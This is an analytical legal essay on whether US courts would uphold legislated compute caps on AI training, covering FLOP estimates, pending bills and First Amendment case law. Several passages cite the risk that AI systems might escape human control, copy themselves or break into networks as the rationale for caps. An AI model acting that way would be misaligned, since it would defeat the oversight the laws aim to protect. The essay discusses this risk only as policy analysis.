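# Constitutional obstacles to legislated caps on AI training

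## What a training cap is and what a court would ask about it

A training cap is a law that forbids anyone to train an AI model above a stated amount of computation or level of capability. Most AI regulation governs what people do with a finished model, such as screening job applicants or generating fake images of real people. A training cap stops developers from building the model in the first place. The usual argument for acting so early is that a sufficiently capable system might escape human control, and by then rules about its use would come too late. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the litigation that AI restrictions would provoke in the United States, makes this argument when it contrasts AI with aviation and finance, where governments wrote the main safety laws after a disaster.

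No court has yet ruled on a legislated training cap, because neither Congress, nor any state, nor the European Union appears to have enacted one. Members of Congress proposed several in 2026. Anyone assessing how such a law would fare in court has to reason from cases about other subjects.

A judge would ask whether the legislature had the power to pass the cap and whether the cap restricts something the constitution protects. If it does, the judge would ask how strong a justification the government must give. The judge would not decide whether the cap is wise. The answers depend a good deal on exactly what the law forbids, and understanding that requires some knowledge of what training is.

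### Code, weights and FLOP

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its developers write code that fixes the shape of the function, and training sets the billions of numbers in it, called parameters. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program measures how far off the prediction was and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of tokens, the parameters have settled into useful values, called the model weights, which determine how the model turns inputs into outputs.

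Engineers can write and read a model's code, but its weights are a file of numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can read as text. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. A training cap is hard to classify under this distinction because it lets developers write and publish the code and only forbids them to run it past a certain point.

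That point is usually a number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with decimals. A training run's total FLOP measures how much computation it used, regardless of chip speed.

Developers estimate the total before they start, with a rule of thumb:

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six has a simple origin. To make a prediction, the model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. So a model with 10^12 parameters (a trillion), trained on 2 × 10^14 tokens, needs

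6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^14 = 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would take a little under a year to complete this training run. If the law set a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the run would exceed it by a fifth. The developer could comply by cutting the training text to about 1.67 × 10^14 tokens or by building a somewhat smaller model.

The estimate has gaps that a drafter would need to close. Many large models activate only some of their parameters for any one token, and only the active ones count. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the same text would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, well under the limit. The estimate also leaves out the computation used to generate practice answers in later stages of training. And a statute has to define a single "run", or developers will split one long run into several short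 ones.

### The forms a cap can take

The simplest training cap is a compute ceiling, a number of FLOP that no training run may exceed. Developers can work out beforehand whether a planned run is lawful, which is a major legal advantage. But compute is only a proxy for danger. As training methods improve, developers get more capability from the same number of operations, so a fixed ceiling allows models that its drafters meant to stop. The treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledges a similar problem, saying that the agreement would suffice with present technology but that new development methods could make it less effective.

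Several existing laws impose duties on developers whose training compute passes a threshold, but allow them to keep training. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Developers above that threshold must publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, also of 2025, uses a compute threshold in much the same way.

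A capability ban defines the forbidden system by what it can do rather than by a number. The leading example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on September 23, 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that either beats people at most kinds of cognitive work or could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. The sponsors' short summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is broader. It also includes systems that only match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The difference between "match" and "beat" could decide whether a particular model is legal, and critics will probably call either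 wording too vague to enforce.

The bill also covers systems well short of superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a hostile article in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the bill's provisions on "precursor" characteristics, meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason points out that the sponsors described existing models as able to automate such research when they announced the bill. If they were right, the bill would outlaw products already in use.

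Developers may also violate any capability ban before finding out, because nobody can measure what a model can do until training has produced it. The penalties in this bill make that risk serious. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution. Criminal liability covers reckless as well as intentional violations, as Reason notes.

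The same bill contains a different kind of cap, a pause on work on advanced AI systems. The sponsors' section-by-section summary, as Stan reports it, defines these as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The trillion-parameter run worked out above is 120 times that size. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. It is therefore a compute ceiling without a fixed end date. Its length would depend on how quickly a future government hires people and writes regulations, so an administration that disliked AI could prolong it by doing nothing. The EU uses the same threshold to trigger duties, so a run that a developer must report to the Commission in Europe would be unlawful in the United States during the pause.

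After the pause, the bill would require any company that builds or sells advanced AI to get a license, called a charter, from the new department. Licensing forbids an activity to anyone an agency has not approved. Mark and Scher call this approval regulation and take as their models the agencies that certify aircraft, approve drugs and license nuclear reactors. They note that an agency could require approval for training a model, releasing its weights or offering access to it online. Only a license to train is a training cap. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, by which point the company would already have trained it.

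Legislators can also restrict data centers. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the Senate on March 25, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers nationwide. It covers any site used to develop or operate AI models "at scale". It also covers sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have either liquid cooling or the wiring to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. Those features are typical of AI hardware, but the bill does not require proof that a site trains models.

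The moratorium has no end date either. It would end only after Congress passed laws ensuring, among many other things, that the government approves AI products before release, that workers share in the economic gains, and that data centers do not raise consumers' electricity bills. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. A separate export ban would start on enactment and would not end with the moratorium. It would cover computing hardware bound for AI data centers, or for large-scale training, in countries without comparable laws.

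Sanders said that the bill seeks to slow the advance of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026). It would do so indirectly, by blocking new data centers. Owners of existing sites could still devote all their chips to a single enormous training run, but the moratorium would stop construction of a data center used only to answer users' questions. Of all these forms, it is still the one governments have the most experience with. More than 100 localities had enacted moratoriums on data center construction in the year before May 2026, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke in *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026). Most of the local arguments concern power, water and noise, and the resulting lawsuits are about land and money.

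The newest proposal would leave the limit to an agency. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November 2026, and a discussion draft followed within weeks. Hashim and colleagues quote the most relevant clause, which would let CAISI, the AI standards center in the Department of Commerce, require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" of their frontier models, or on what goes into developing them. The clause could produce a limit on how much more capable each model may be than the last, or a ceiling on compute, the most obvious input, without Congress voting on a figure. CAISI could also demand a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

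The rest of the draft resembles a licensing scheme with inspectors. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release. The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. When Jacobs announced the outline, she spoke of civil penalties, not prison terms like those in the Sanders–Casar bill, and described the proposal as a floor that states could build on (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

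None of these bills is law, and Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described the Sanders–Casar bill as unlikely to pass in the Congress where it was introduced.

### Three invented statutes

Real bills mix several forms of cap and change between drafts. The three simpler laws below were invented to keep the legal questions separate. No legislature has proposed them in these words.

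- **The federal example cap.** Until the end of 2029, no training run in the United States may use more than 10^27 FLOP.
- **The state example cap.** One state enacts the same limit, in one of two versions. Version (a) bans training above the limit inside the state. Version (b) bans offering in the state any model trained above the limit, wherever the training took place.
- **The EU example cap.** The European Union enacts the same limit as a regulation, for training runs in the Union.

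These caps all limit the compute used in training and have an end date. They don't define superintelligence or let an official decide who may train, so they avoid some of the easiest objections to the real bills. They still face the central objection that the government has forbidden a private party to carry out a large computation. The state cap has two versions because regulating computers within the state raises different problems from closing the state's market to a model trained in another state or country.

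### How hard a US court would look

American courts require stronger reasons for some laws than for others. They first identify the right that a law restricts, which determines how closely they examine the government's case. There are three levels of scrutiny.

Rational basis review is the most lenient standard. A law survives if a court can conceive of a legitimate reason for it, even if the legislature never considered that reason or gathered evidence for it. The challenger has to rule out every such reason, and rarely succeeds. Courts apply this standard to ordinary economic regulation, including rules that ruin a line of business.

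Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to most laws that burden speech without regard to its content, such as a limit on the volume of concerts in a park. The government must show that the law serves an important interest and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The law can survive even if a somewhat less restrictive alternative exists, but the government cannot rely on speculation about harm.

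Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech because of what it expresses, and to a few other serious intrusions on rights. The government must prove that the law pursues a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. It usually loses, but in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015) the Supreme Court upheld a rule against judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money.

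The level of scrutiny a court applies often decides the case. Texas passed a law that requires pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages, and three courts reviewed the same age-check rule under three different levels. A federal trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law. The court of appeals applied rational basis review and let the age checks go ahead. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the requirement, though three dissenting justices would have applied strict scrutiny.

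The choice of standard would matter even more for a training cap, because the evidence of danger is disputed and much of it concerns models that do not exist yet. Under rational basis review, that uncertainty helps the government. Congress may reasonably suppose that larger runs could produce systems nobody can control, so the federal example cap survives. Under strict scrutiny, the government would have to prove the danger and explain why it needed a flat ban at 10^27 FLOP instead of testing and licensing large models. Challengers could cite the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft as existing alternatives.

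These levels apply to claims about individual rights. Courts use different tests to decide whether a state has intruded on interstate trade or federal authority, or whether the government owes compensation for property, and EU law has its own tests. The first dispute over the federal example cap would be about which level applies, which depends on whether training a model is a form of speech. Mark and Scher describe the First Amendment's protection of software and of language model development as an open legal question.

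## Whether training a model counts as speech

The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech. Courts have long read "speech" to include music, painting, film and symbolic acts such as burning a flag, but they have never extended it to every act from which an onlooker could learn something. Before a court picks a level of scrutiny, it has to decide whether the law restricts speech at all, which lawyers call the question of coverage. A law that restricts covered speech can still survive if the government's reasons are good enough, while one that doesn't usually gets only rational basis review.

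The First Amendment might cover a model's source code, its training run, its weights or the text it produces. The federal example cap forbids only the training run, but the existing cases are about the other three, so lawyers on both sides would have to argue from what judges and scholars have concluded about those.

### Source code

The first important cases were about encryption. In the 1990s, US export rules treated encryption software as a weapon and required a license to publish it. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him publish either the source code or the paper describing it, and he sued. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code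 to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It took no position on object code, the machine-readable version that a computer translates source code into before running it.

That opinion has no legal force, because the full Ninth Circuit withdrew it after agreeing to rehear the case. The government then loosened its encryption rules before the rehearing took place. *Bernstein* still became famous in Silicon Valley as the case that established that "code is speech". In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2024) thinks the slogan is far too broad. He reads the case as showing only that something can be speech even though it is written in code.

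The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It sent the case back to the trial court to apply intermediate scrutiny, under which the government could cite what the code does as a reason to regulate it.

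A year later the Second Circuit decided *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, about a program that unlocks the copy protection on DVDs. Eric Corley had posted the program online in source and object form. The court accepted that the First Amendment covers code, in either form, when one programmer shows it to another. It still upheld the order against Corley, because the statute was aimed at the program's capacity to unlock discs. The court also said that commands a programmer gives to a computer are never protected speech. That remark weakens any claim of a right to train, since an engineer who starts a training run is giving commands to computers.

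Later courts have mostly taken the same approach. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) describes a 2022 D.C. Circuit case in which the government conceded that code written for people to read is expressive. The government still won under intermediate scrutiny because the law targeted the code's function.

The newest appeals ruling involves Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files from which a 3D printer can make a working plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The company sued, and in February 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of its case. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) accepted that the First Amendment can cover code but refused to presume that it does.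 A challenger must show that the specific use of code burdened by the law communicates ideas. Code with no expressive purpose, use or intent gets no First Amendment protection.

Krause rejected the comparison of code with a musical score. Playing music is always expressive, she wrote, whereas code can make a machine carry out a task that expresses nothing. She added that code does not count as protected speech just because people could learn from it. In an example she took from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, robbing a bank is a good way to teach someone how to do it, but nobody has a constitutional right to rob a bank.

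In place of a general rule, Krause listed what courts should look at:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source or object code;
- how people use it in context;
- who is communicating through it, and with whom;
- what purpose it serves;
- what, if anything, it communicates.

Defense Distributed lost because its complaint listed file formats without explaining which files a printer could use or what ideas the files conveyed. The trial judge had invited the company to add the missing facts, but it had declined.

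Observers disagree about who won. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) described the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of winning First Amendment protection for their code. The company's own lawyers treat it as a defeat on the law as well as the facts. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Blackman and Flores (2026) asked the Supreme Court to resolve what they call a split between the Third and Sixth Circuits over when a court should consider what code does. Under *Junger*, the First Amendment covers code that communicates, and the court considers the code's function later, when it weighs the government's justification. The Third Circuit considers function at the start, so the government may never have to justify the law.

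By early December 2026, the Supreme Court had not said whether it would hear *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). New Jersey had waived its right to respond, but in September the Court asked it to respond, which suggests that at least one justice was interested. The state filed its opposition on November 25, according to the Court's docket.

Whatever the Court does will matter more for laws against publishing AI code than for a training cap. Bernstein, Junger, Corley and Defense Distributed all wanted to give code to other people, and their cases did not depend on a right to run it. Under the federal example cap, a developer could post on a public website the complete program for a 10^28 FLOP training run. *Junger* would protect the posting, but a right to publish a program does not include a right to run it at any scale.

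### Weights

The scholarly argument about weights began with export controls too. In 2024 a US agency asked for comments on the risks and benefits of AI models whose weights anyone can download, and the Commerce Department was reportedly considering restricting the export of some AI systems. In a comment led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, many civil-society groups and academics relied on the cases about source code to warn that courts might find that export controls on publishing weights implicate the First Amendment and obstruct scientific discussion.

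Rozenshtein wrote his article to answer them. He argues that people use source code to explain ideas to each other, but use weights to make a machine perform inference, which means applying the model to an input. He prints the source code of a toy model beside its weights to show the difference. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer cannot make sense of the weights by reading them.

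He considers the objection that weights are scientific data, a compressed record of the text on which the developer trained the model. Like weights, raw seismograph readings mean little to a reader, but the First Amendment might well protect their publication. He answers that people mainly use weights to operate a model, even if the weights also record data. He concedes that a ban on distributing weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights. He also concedes that someone might release weights as a protest against AI regulation. The release would then be symbolic conduct, and the government would need an important reason, unrelated to the message, to stop it.

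Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion about weights but would treat a model's algorithms differently. Engineers write training algorithms as text, discuss them with colleagues and learn them in graduate courses, whereas nobody discusses a model's parameters one by one. Mark and Scher compare software to the plans for a skyscraper, which communicate ideas among architects and builders but also specify elevator shafts and fire exits. The First Amendment does not protect the functional parts just because the plans also communicate. They add that courts may give a company's proprietary algorithms less protection than Bernstein's academic work.

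The case against protecting weights is strong, but it is weaker for weights shared for research. Some researchers study weights directly, using software to find out how a model represents facts or makes decisions, and they need to exchange the files to check each other's work. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit accepted that programmers can communicate with each other even through object code. Under Krause's list of factors, a laboratory that publishes weights for other scientists to examine would have a much stronger claim to protection than a company that ships them inside a product. But Krause also compared printable-gun files to aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as technical tools even though they convey information, and most released weights probably resemble those charts.

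The outcome of this debate would decide a challenge to a ban on releasing weights. It would also matter a good deal for version (b) of the state example cap, which bans offering a finished model. It is only indirectly relevant to the federal example cap, because that law does not stop anyone from sharing existing weights.

### Outputs

The text a model produces looks more like speech than anything else a developer makes. Few lawyers think today's models have rights of their own. Atkinson and colleagues cite a 1983 appeals court decision that dismissed a free-speech claim on behalf of Blackie the talking cat, because a cat is not a "person" under the Bill of Rights. The serious disagreement is about whether a human's rights are at stake when a model writes something.

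Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that no human speaks through a model's output. Developers build general-purpose models to produce almost anything, including opinions that neither the developer nor the user holds. Asking a question does not make the user the author of the answer, and Salib thinks a developer is no more the speaker than a parent is when a child talks. He would still treat models as tools that help people speak and listen, like loudspeakers, which courts protect, but less than speech itself.

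Atkinson and colleagues go further, arguing that speech requires an intention to communicate and that language models have none. If the output is not speech, users have little or no First Amendment right to receive it. They limit the claim to general-purpose models and accept that a developer who directs a model to convey a particular message may be speaking through it.

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson begin with the rights of the people who read a model's output. The Supreme Court has often protected people's right to read and hear things, even when the source had no rights of its own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad, because the law violated the American readers' First Amendment rights. On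 this view, a model's answer can inform a reader just as a foreign pamphlet can. Volokh and his coauthors also stress that people use models to write things of their own, and that the First Amendment protects the writer's choice of tools.

Mark and Scher accept most of the argument about tools. A person who uses a model to draft a letter or make a picture is speaking, even if the result differs from what they had in mind. They are more doubtful about a right that belongs to the audience alone, because people can hear things that are not speech, such as a tree falling in a forest.

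The two camps disagree about whether protection depends on a speaker's intent or on the value of the words to the recipient. The Supreme Court has not settled this for AI. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised it in her concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. The majority said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. Barrett distinguished a company that uses an algorithm to carry out its own decisions from one that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide what counts. She doubted that a human makes an expressive choice in the second case. No other justice joined her opinion and it is not binding, but a court looking for a reason to treat AI output differently would probably start there.

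A trial judge took up the issue the next year, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company after her teenage son killed himself. He had been talking to a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot says, as it protects films and games. Judge Anne Conway refused, writing that the company had compared chatbots to protected media without explaining "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as quoted by Courthouse News.

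Conway said she was not prepared to call the output speech at that stage, which left open whether the First Amendment protects it. In the same order, she let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", according to a report on Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment site. FIRE, a free-speech organization, argued in a brief that the decision broke with a long tradition of extending the First Amendment to new media. The tradition is real, but the earlier media it covered, such as films and video games, carried messages that people had composed.

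Courts will probably protect much AI-generated text, mainly for the sake of the people who write with it or read it. That argument covers less of what models do than it did in 2023, because models are now used much of the time as agents, which write software and send commands to other computers without addressing a person. The remark in *Corley* about commands to computers would exclude much of that output.

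Even strong protection for outputs would not settle whether a training cap is constitutional. The cap bans no text, and users could keep using every lawful model. They would be objecting that they cannot receive the outputs of a model that does not exist yet. The Supreme Court has said that the right to receive speech presupposes a willing speaker, and a future model is at best a hypothetical speaker.

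### The argument for a right to compute

Developers therefore need an argument that connects the training run to the speech it makes possible. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?*, an opinion article from the early years of generative AI, considers a hypothetical law against training or using models beyond a certain size. Its defenders would say that the law limits computation and affects artists and writers only incidentally. Its opponents would answer that people use generative AI chiefly to produce prose, pictures, music and video, so a limit on computation is in effect a limit on expression. The article does not say which side is right. Some states have since passed laws establishing a right to compute, but those laws do not change what the First Amendment covers.

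The best precedents for the developers are about making recordings. Illinois once made it a crime to record a conversation without everyone's consent, even when the speakers were police officers working in public. In *ACLU v. Alvarez* (2012), the Seventh Circuit held that the First Amendment covers the act of recording, because the right to publish a recording would mean little if the state could forbid people to make one. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly in *Anderson v. City of Hermosa Beach* (2010), when it struck down a ban on tattoo parlors and refused to separate the finished tattoo from the process of tattooing. And in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), a case about violent video games, the Supreme Court remarked that it makes no difference whether a law regulates creating speech, distributing it or consuming it.

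A developer could argue that if a model's outputs are speech, training is the step that creates them, and the government cannot evade the First Amendment by intervening early. But training does not create any particular output, so it is closer to building a printing press than to printing a pamphlet. Someone who films the police ends up with a film they want to show, whereas a developer who finishes a training run has a model that may later write a poem, a tax return or a program that controls a pump, depending on what users ask for.

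That comparison doesn't defeat the argument, because the Constitution gives presses some protection. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the ink and paper used in publications. Ink is not speech, and the state showed no sign of wanting to censor anyone. But the tax singled out the press, and because the first $100,000 worth of ink and paper each year was exempt, only a few large publishers paid it. A training cap also restricts an input and affects only a few large companies.

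In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York officials wanted to close an adult bookstore because customers were using it for prostitution. The owners argued that closing a bookstore restricts the sale of books. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not apply, since the state was responding to prostitution and would have closed any other building used in the same way. The Court said that a law about conduct triggers First Amendment scrutiny when the conduct being penalized has a significant expressive element, or when the law inevitably singles out people engaged in expression, as the tax on ink and paper had done.

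The government would say that the federal example cap fits neither description, because it is triggered by the number of arithmetic operations, whether the developer is training a model to write novels, predict the weather or steer a car. The developers' better reply is that the cap looks neutral but in practice singles out makers of expressive tools, since the companies that can afford a run above 10^27 FLOP are mostly building general-purpose models that produce language and images. I expect most judges would find this less convincing than the argument in the tax case, because Minnesota's tax applied to publications by its terms. But a statute that limited only "generative AI" or "large language models" would give the challengers the singling out they need.

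Developers would also quote *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had restricted the sale and use of records showing which drugs each doctor prescribes, so that drug companies could not use them to target their marketing. The Supreme Court struck down the law, writing that the "creation and dissemination of information are speech". That seems to cover training, which creates a model out of information. Krause read the case more narrowly. She considered the sentence unnecessary to the decision and thought the law failed because Vermont was trying to suppress marketing messages it disliked.

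Even on a broader reading, *Sorrell* would not fit well as a precedent for challenging a compute ceiling. Vermont's law determined who could use which information and for what purpose, while the example cap leaves those decisions to the developer. The company with the trillion-parameter model could comply by dropping whichever sixth of its training text it chose.

### How a court would probably classify the federal example cap

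The Supreme Court most recently addressed the line between speech and conduct in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado had forbidden licensed counselors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who only talks with her clients, sued. The lower courts classified her counseling as professional conduct and applied rational basis review, but the Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one. The Court held that the law, as applied to Chiles, restricted what she could say based on viewpoint, and that calling her words a "treatment" did not turn them into conduct.

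The decision helps developers because it requires a court to look at what the law does in the case at hand, even if the law regulates only conduct in most other cases. Congress could not defeat a First Amendment claim just by declaring that training is "computation". An artist or a university with an expressive reason for a very large training run could bring a narrower challenge than a big AI company could, although such a run would cost far more than most of them could spend.

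*Chiles* probably helps the government on the central point. The Supreme Court said that a law may burden speech without triggering strict scrutiny if it restricts speech only because the speech is bound up with unlawful conduct, such as an offer to sell contraband. A law may also avoid strict scrutiny if it restricts expressive conduct only for reasons unrelated to the message. The Court's example, borrowed from *Sorrell*, is a ban on outdoor fires, which may stop a protester from burning a flag. The federal example cap resembles that ban because it applies to every large run and an official can enforce it without knowing what the model will write.

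Krause's factors support the same conclusion. The training program may be readable, but nobody reads it while it runs. An engineer is communicating with a machine to adjust numbers until the model's predictions improve. Developers could object that they express views through a model when they choose its training text and shape its tone and values, much as an editor shapes an anthology. Those choices may express views, and a law that dictated them would face a serious First Amendment challenge, but a limit on total FLOP does not dictate them.

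The government could still weaken its position through the reasons it gives for a cap. Congress would be regulating what models do if it acted because they might escape human control, copy themselves or break into computer networks, but it would be regulating what they communicate if it acted because they might persuade voters or explain how to make a pathogen. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where it treated a ban on material support for terrorist groups as a regulation of speech when the government applied it to people who wanted to give those groups expert advice. Developers would search the hearings and the statute for concerns about what models communicate and use them to argue for strict scrutiny, so a careful drafter would leave those concerns out of the findings.

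A court would most likely classify the cap as a content-neutral regulation of conduct with some incidental effect on speech. It could then follow *Arcara* and apply rational basis review. I think a cautious judge would more likely assume, without deciding, that the First Amendment applies and use intermediate scrutiny, as the Supreme Court did in 2025 with the law that forced a sale of TikTok. *Arcara* is an imperfect precedent here because the bookstore's owners could sell the same books at another address, whereas under the federal example cap nobody could lawfully train the larger model anywhere in the United States until the end of 2029.

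Courts would be much more likely to strike down the cap if it banned publication. They presume that a prior restraint, a rule that blocks speech before it is published, is unconstitutional, and the panel in *Bernstein* treated the encryption licensing requirement as one. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat any scheme that made AI research secret the same way, and think it could survive only if the government showed that disclosure posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

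In practice, a ban on training can go further than a ban on publication. A company forbidden to release a model can still use it internally, but a cap prevents the model from being built at all. First Amendment law still treats the ban on publication as more serious, because it stops one person from telling another something the first already knows. The federal example cap leaves researchers free to publish every paper, dataset and line of code they have, including complete instructions for an illegal training run. If Congress also banned sharing those instructions to make the limit easier to enforce, developers could challenge that part of the law under *Junger* without having to establish a right to compute.

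## Whether a cap would survive First Amendment review

If a court assumes that the federal example cap burdens some speech, it must then decide how strong the government's reasons need to be. That depends mainly on whether the cap restricts speech because of what the speech expresses.

### Content-based and content-neutral laws

A law is content-based if its text singles out speech by topic, idea or message. For example, Illinois once banned picketing outside homes but made an exception for peaceful labor pickets, so a police officer had to read the signs to know who was breaking the law. A law with neutral wording is also content-based if legislators passed it because they disliked a message, or if nobody can justify it without referring to what people say. Courts apply strict scrutiny to both kinds of law. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026)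 notes that courts are especially hostile to laws that favor one viewpoint over another.

Content-neutral laws get intermediate scrutiny because they are less likely to remove particular ideas from public debate. The text of the example federal cap mentions only a number of operations, so challengers would have to attack the reasons behind it or show that it singles out certain speakers.

The government might argue for a test even more lenient than intermediate scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the Supreme Court has been inconsistent about laws that mainly regulate conduct and burden speech only incidentally, sometimes applying intermediate scrutiny and sometimes a test close to rational basis review. A sensible drafter would prepare for intermediate scrutiny, since a cap that passes it would also pass the more lenient test.

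### The O'Brien test

The usual test for laws of this kind comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). In 1965 Congress made it a crime to knowingly destroy or mutilate a draft registration certificate. In March 1966 David O'Brien burned his on the steps of the South Boston Courthouse. He told the jury that he had wanted to win other people over to his antiwar beliefs.

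The Court doubted that an act becomes speech whenever the person doing it means to express an idea. It assumed that O'Brien's act was expressive enough to bring in the First Amendment, and upheld his conviction anyway. A law that burdens expression in this incidental way is valid if it meets four conditions:

1. The government has the constitutional power to pass it.
2. It furthers an important or substantial interest.
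3. That interest is unrelated to suppressing expression.
4. It restricts expression no more than is essential to that interest.

The draft-card law in United States v. O'Brien met all four requirements. Congress had the power to pass it because the Constitution lets Congress raise armies. The law served an important interest by protecting certificates that proved a man had registered and carried a reminder to tell his draft board when he moved. That interest was unrelated to suppressing expression, since the law applied equally to someone who destroyed a card in private. And the law restricted no more speech than necessary, because it forbade only the destruction of certificates and left O'Brien free to denounce the draft in any other way.

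The federal example cap would meet most of the conditions too. Congress would rely on its power over interstate commerce, which raises a separate dispute. Preventing an AI system from escaping human control is an important interest unrelated to anyone's opinions. The difficult condition is that the law restrict expression no more than is essential, but later decisions relaxed it to the ordinary standard of intermediate scrutiny, which allows somewhat more restriction than that. The government also has to show that it would achieve its aim less effectively without the law.

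O'Brien also argued that Congress had really wanted to silence protesters. The Court refused to strike down an otherwise valid law over its supposed purpose. That gives a cap some protection against stray remarks by its sponsors, but later cases treat a law as content-based if the government adopted it because it disagreed with a message.

### Burdens that fall on a few speakers

Minnesota's tax on ink and paper, which the previous section compared with a compute limit, shows how a law that looks neutral can still raise First Amendment problems. Because the tax exempted small users, only 11 publishers owed it in 1974. They produced 14 of the state's 388 paid-circulation newspapers, and one company, the Star Tribune, paid $608,634 of the $893,355 collected.

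In *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that a legislature that taxes every business has to answer politically to all of them, which keeps the rate bearable. If it taxes only a few newspapers, it can threaten them with ruin, and the threat alone may soften their coverage. Minnesota therefore needed a compelling interest that it could not serve without treating the press differently. Raising revenue did not qualify, because the state could have taxed businesses generally. The Court confirmed in *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991), another tax case, that challengers do not have to prove that the legislature intended to censor.

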